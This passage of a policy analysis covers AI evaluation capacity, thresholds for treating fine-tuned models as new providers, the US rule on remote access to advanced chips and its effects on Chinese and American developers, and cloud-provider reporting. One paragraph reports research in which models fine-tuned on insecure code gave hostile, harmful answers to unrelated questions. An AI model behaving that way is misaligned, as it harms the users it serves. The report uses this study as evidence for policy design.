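The centre has little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At an assumed $300,000 a year per specialist, that would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want its findings to be independent.

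Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no legal power to make labs submit their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In September, the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Labs restored access after 17 days.

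Britain's AI Security Institute depends on its relationships with American labs, much as Cursor depended on its suppliers. Google DeepMind has signed a new research agreement with the institute, but a lab's government can still interrupt access. The institute can test open-weight models without permission. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattacks and related tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

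### What another developer adds

CAISI's 40 evaluations average about two a month over the roughly 20 months between its first agreements and the May announcement. A new developer that released three models a year would add about an eighth to the centre's workload if each model were tested once. The centre would also need an agreement with the developer, secure access and staff who understood the developer's systems. Microsoft's decision to build has already created some of this work. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor probably saved some, since evaluators can now deal with one company instead of two.

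Shared tools make each additional developer cheaper to test. Several countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the British institute to help private testing companies grow. The Commission has acknowledged that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may test differently. A company that hires its own evaluator may therefore get a more favourable result than another evaluator would have given.

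Modified copies could add more work for evaluators than new frontier developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full evaluation of a base model takes 100 working days and a check on a modified copy takes 20. If 50 companies use one supplier's model through its API, evaluators only have to test that model, which takes 100 days. If each company instead downloads the model and modifies it, testing the original and every copy takes 1,100 days. Under a rule that required checks on only the two most heavily modified copies, the total would fall to 140 days, but 48 copies would go unchecked.

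A single supplier can also correct a fault for all 50 customers at once, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But if evaluators miss a fault in the supplier's model, all 50 customers have it. Testing only the supplier's model can also miss risks that come from the customers' products, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once a customer connects it to bank accounts or company servers.

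### Small changes can matter

Evidence suggests that more training does not always mean more risk, so the one-third rule may not be a good way to choose which copies to check. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on a few thousand examples of insecure code. Some of the resulting models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers had not trained them to do. The additional training was tiny compared with a third of the training used for the original models.

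A base model's test results are weak evidence about a copy that has had even a small amount of further training. But the finding does not mean that every fine-tuned model is dangerous, since the models misbehaved only some of the time and the researchers had chosen unusual training data. Small changes can be deliberate and useful, like Thomson Reuters' edit to its model's political answers. Harvey and Thomson Reuters also have good commercial reasons to notice if their models start behaving badly.

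The one-third limit is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so the Commission could treat a company that makes a small but dangerous modification as a new provider. But the Commission would have to know about the modification, and a company below the limit has little reason to report it. A cheaper way to find such cases would be to require a short set of standard safety tests after any modification of a highly capable model, and reserve full evaluations for modified models that do badly.

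### How duties on one company affect another

Rules for one layer of the industry can affect another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market in which two competing companies fine-tune a developer's AI model on the developer's computers. The companies prepare their data, pay the developer to train and run the adapted models, and sell the results to consumers.

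In this model, a policy that forces the two companies to compete harder on price can leave consumers worse off. Lower prices reduce what each company earns from a better product, so each does less fine-tuning, and quality falls. Such a policy helps consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, so it may stop working as computing gets cheaper. Subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low. Policies that increase competition on quality always help consumers, but they move profit from the two companies to the developer.

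Qian and colleagues study consumers' gains, not safety, and the companies in their analysis cannot take the model's weights with them if they leave. They give Harvey and Thomson Reuters as examples of companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models, but both have since built on open weights. Their reasoning still helps in analysing safety duties, which make whatever triggers them more expensive. A duty on companies that modify models makes modification less attractive. A duty on the original developer probably raises the price of access, and some customers would respond by moving to open-weight models, which would leave evaluators with more copies to check.

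A threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. If the additional duties cost a company $5 million a year and training past the threshold would earn it only $3 million, it will stop at one third of the base model's training compute. Cursor would be unlikely to stop there, because it would have to give up about 94% of its training. But it could start from a larger model. The 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Cursor added to Kimi would be no more than a third of the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP base model, so by the Commission's indicator Cursor would not be a provider, even though it had done the same amount of training on a more powerful model.

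## What compute controls can reach: the American rule on remote use of chips

The European and Californian laws mostly rely on developers to report how much computing power they used. A government can act earlier by controlling who gets the chips. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets Chinese developers, but it also affects American companies that build on those developers' open-weight models.

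### Why governments control chips

Only a few firms can make the chips used to train frontier models. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and three companies supply almost all of the high-speed memory these chips use. A government with influence over these firms can affect nearly every large training run in the world.

A few companies also own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, leaving about 29% for everyone else, including all Chinese companies.

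Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips. If each used about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster drew about 32 megawatts, as much as roughly 27,000 American homes.

Chips are easier to count when they leave the factory than after several resales. The research firm SemiAnalysis says it tracks where every AI chip goes. Using its data, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts each, that would be about 750,000 chips, or 47 clusters the size of Microsoft's.

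The public evidence for this is weaker than the firm suggests. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there, but China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The figures also include ordinary servers. Nanos and his co-authors argue that the average prices of servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, point to AI chips. This inference is reasonable, but the total of 1.5 gigawatts comes from a private model that outsiders cannot check.

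### Who needs a licence

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. Since November 2023, they have needed a licence to receive such chips even at subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore use a data centre in Malaysia full of chips that it could not legally have bought.

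The new rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must apply for the licence, not the Chinese customer. They need it when they have "knowledge" that a data centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

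"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of nearly 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

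In practice a chip might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak. At that speed, 760 chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is Europe's threshold for systemic risk. A training run as large as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would take them a little over seven months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for useful work without a licence, but such a cluster would be too slow for a developer that releases a major model every six months.

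The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions, which the table shows with some other examples.

| Situation | Licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes |
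| A German data centre rents 500 H100s to the same developer | No, because this is below the threshold |
| An American company imports chips into Malaysia for its own use | No, if the exporter reports monthly |
| A Chinese online shop rents chips to recommend products | No |
| A Chinese company builds a data centre in the United States and uses it from abroad | No, by SemiAnalysis's account |

The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work across a network. A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of several sites, but training one model across them would probably link them. Dividing the chips among sites would work better for answering customers' requests, which each site can handle separately. SemiAnalysis likewise expects Chinese labs may train at home and serve customers from abroad, according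 to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The "knowledge" requirement may be harder to enforce than the threshold, because there can be several companies between the chipmaker and the user. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian firm YTL. An exporter in such a chain may know only its direct customer. American export law counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, which discourages exporters from choosing not to ask. But the government still has to prove what they were aware of.

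### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is a worst-case forecast, and no model released so far can show the rule's effect. Moonshot may keep some of its overseas computing because some data centres may get licences, and those that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

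Moonshot was already short of chips before the rule. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July the company stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers because it could not meet demand. Other Chinese developers are short of chips too. According to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), reports in November described how DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations with users who did not pay.

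Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The Business Times reports that the model was late partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Attributing the whole delay to the rule would therefore overstate its effect.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else has paid for, and its growing use in China could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If so, Moonshot may well pass the test of independence used for the companies above, since it could replace any one supplier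 of outputs with another. It would have more difficulty if all the American labs blocked it at once.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. At that distance, Moonshot would drop off a list of frontier developers that cuts off at six months behind. Chip controls can therefore reduce the number of frontier developers without stopping anyone from training a model.

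### What American builders would do

Harvey, which built its legal model on Kimi K3, would see no effect at first because it has already downloaded the weights and can run them on American chips. Its risk is that the next Kimi model will arrive late or not at all. A company that pays for Moonshot's own service is more exposed, as the pause in July showed.

The size of that risk depends on how fast a base model falls behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. If Moonshot released a new model every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release, its latest model would be between three and nine months behind, or six on average. With a year between releases, it would be between three and fifteen months behind, or nine on average.

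A company in Harvey's position would then have three choices:

- **Switch to another base.** This is probably the cheapest response. Harvey could repeat its training run for a little over $1 million. Suppose that in June 2027 Moonshot has released nothing new, while Amazon has released a successor to Ergo that is again six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro would by then be nine months behind, so switching would gain three months.
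- **Buy more from closed suppliers.** The invented example in the first section included a 10% yearly risk that no suitable open-weight successor appears. With that risk, building was worth $38 million a year and cost $40 million. If the risk rises to 30%, building is worth only $26 million, so the company has a much stronger reason to buy.
- **Train from scratch.** A run the size of Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million in computing at $2 per chip-hour. But Thomson Reuters spent about 90 times as much on its whole project as on its final run, and a base model that keeps up with the frontier needs replacing every few months.

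Most companies would probably switch for routine work and buy for the hardest tasks. Training from scratch makes sense for very few. Cursor chose to train from scratch, but it did so months before the rule and used SpaceX's chips.

Switching only helps if the new base model does not have the same problem. Harvey has experience with GLM and Qwen, but their developers are also Chinese. Thomson Reuters built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba reportedly rented chips in Malaysia too. One American rule can therefore affect the suppliers of several American companies, even when those companies thought they had alternatives. Models such as Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open offer better protection against this risk.

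The rule could also make closed models more expensive, because customers have less bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic when the Kimi model they could switch to is ageing.

Two effects work in the other direction. A chip shortage gives Moonshot a reason to keep publishing Kimi's weights, because companies that run the model on their own computers don't use Moonshot's. Kimi's licence also lets Moonshot charge large companies that sell access to the model.

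The rule also means that data centres that lose Chinese tenants need new ones. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and some Asian operators have approached American clients. According to the Business Times, renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November. The 7% fall may have other causes, but cheaper rental would make every kind of training slightly more attractive to American companies.

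### What $450,000 buys

Chip controls work on base models because training them takes a lot of computing. They hardly affect companies that adapt a base model. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for its final training run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that buys 225,000 chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is

225,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

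or about 3% of a 10²⁵ threshold. The result depends on both assumptions.

| Price per chip-hour | Operations per second | FLOP for $450,000 | Share of 10²⁵ | Cost of reaching 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% | $14 million |
| $2 | 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10²³ | 8% | $5.6 million |
| $7.19 | 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2% | $20 million |
| $7.19 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10²² | 1% | $50 million |

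The higher speed is plausible for a B300 and the lower one for an H100. Even the most generous combination leaves the run at less than a tenth of the threshold.

These figures are all well above the 2 × 10²² FLOP calculated earlier from training tokens. That calculation covered only continued pretraining, while the bill may also include later stages, in which chips spend much of their time generating answers and do less arithmetic per dollar. Converting dollars to FLOP is therefore more useful for setting an upper limit than for estimating the compute used.

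It also works badly for whole budgets. If an inspector knew only that Thomson Reuters had spent $40 million, and assumed it had all gone on chips at the first row's rates, they would suspect a run of 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 100 times larger than the real one could have been.

A Chinese company could do the same work without a licence. A cluster of 760 H100s, about the most the rule allows, would finish 225,000 chip-hours in 12 days. Harvey's 150 chips would also have been below the limit. The United States can use the rule to make it harder for Moonshot to train another Kimi model, but not to find out who is modifying the latest release.

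### Buying, renting and owning

How a company gets its model determines what records others have of it.

| Company's choice | Who has records | What they show | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access to a model | The model's supplier | The account, the number of requests and often their text | Whether the customer trains another model on the answers |
| Rents a cluster | The cloud provider, sometimes through a reseller | Who pays, how many chips and for how long | The data, the code and the purpose |
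| Owns a cluster | Chip sellers, customs officers and the electricity company | Where the chips are, how many there are and how much power they use | What the owner does with them |

When a company switches from buying AI services to owning the chips, it becomes easier to find, because outsiders can see a large building and high electricity use. But they cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers, and there is no longer a supplier who can read the company's requests and might notice misuse.

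A company that adapts open weights leaves the fewest traces. It can download the model without an account and rent a small cluster for a few weeks. Harvey's chips would have drawn about 300 kilowatts, too little to stand out in a commercial data centre. The cloud provider's bill would not show that the customer had started from Kimi.

### Cloud companies as reporters

Cloud companies have the best records of rented chips, so the American government has tried several times to use those records. In January 2024, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires some applicants for chip licences to list their remote users in China and several other countries. Congress may go further, since the House has already passed a bill on remote access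 (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and also rent chips to other developers, which can create a conflict of interest in reporting. A cloud company might report a small competitor's harmless training run to burden it with questions, or overlook a large customer's run. Microsoft, for example, sells cloud services to OpenAI and owns part of it, so a report that delayed OpenAI's next model could cost Microsoft money both as a supplier and as a part-owner.

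Banks face a similar duty to report suspicious customers. Since regulators punish them for missing a case but rarely for reporting too many, they tend to file far more reports than anyone can investigate. Cloud companies would probably do the same if they had to judge which training runs looked dangerous.

Providers' reports are more trustworthy on plain facts. A provider could report the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates of use for every rental above a fixed size. It already needs this information for billing, so it would learn nothing new about a competitor. If it also had to ask about the model's design or purpose, it would learn something new, and customers would have good reason to object. The reports should also go directly to the government, without passing through the provider's own AI researchers.

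The government could check such reports by having customers file their own and comparing the two. A provider that left out a favoured customer would then need that customer to leave out the rental too. The government could also compare the reports with chip sales. A provider that has bought 100,000 chips but reports rentals for only 10,000 should be able to explain how it uses the other 90,000.

Under the new American rule, American companies can bring chips into the five listed countries without a licence if the exporter reports monthly, while their local competitors must apply for one. More of the region's computing may therefore end up with the companies that already own most of the world's supply.

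Checking two reports against each other works only when the chips' owner and the developer are different companies. When Google trains Gemini or Microsoft trains MAI-Base-2 on its own cluster, there is no rental contract and no second company to file a report. An outside inspector would have to start from chip purchases and electricity use, and would need access to the data centre to see what the chips were doing.
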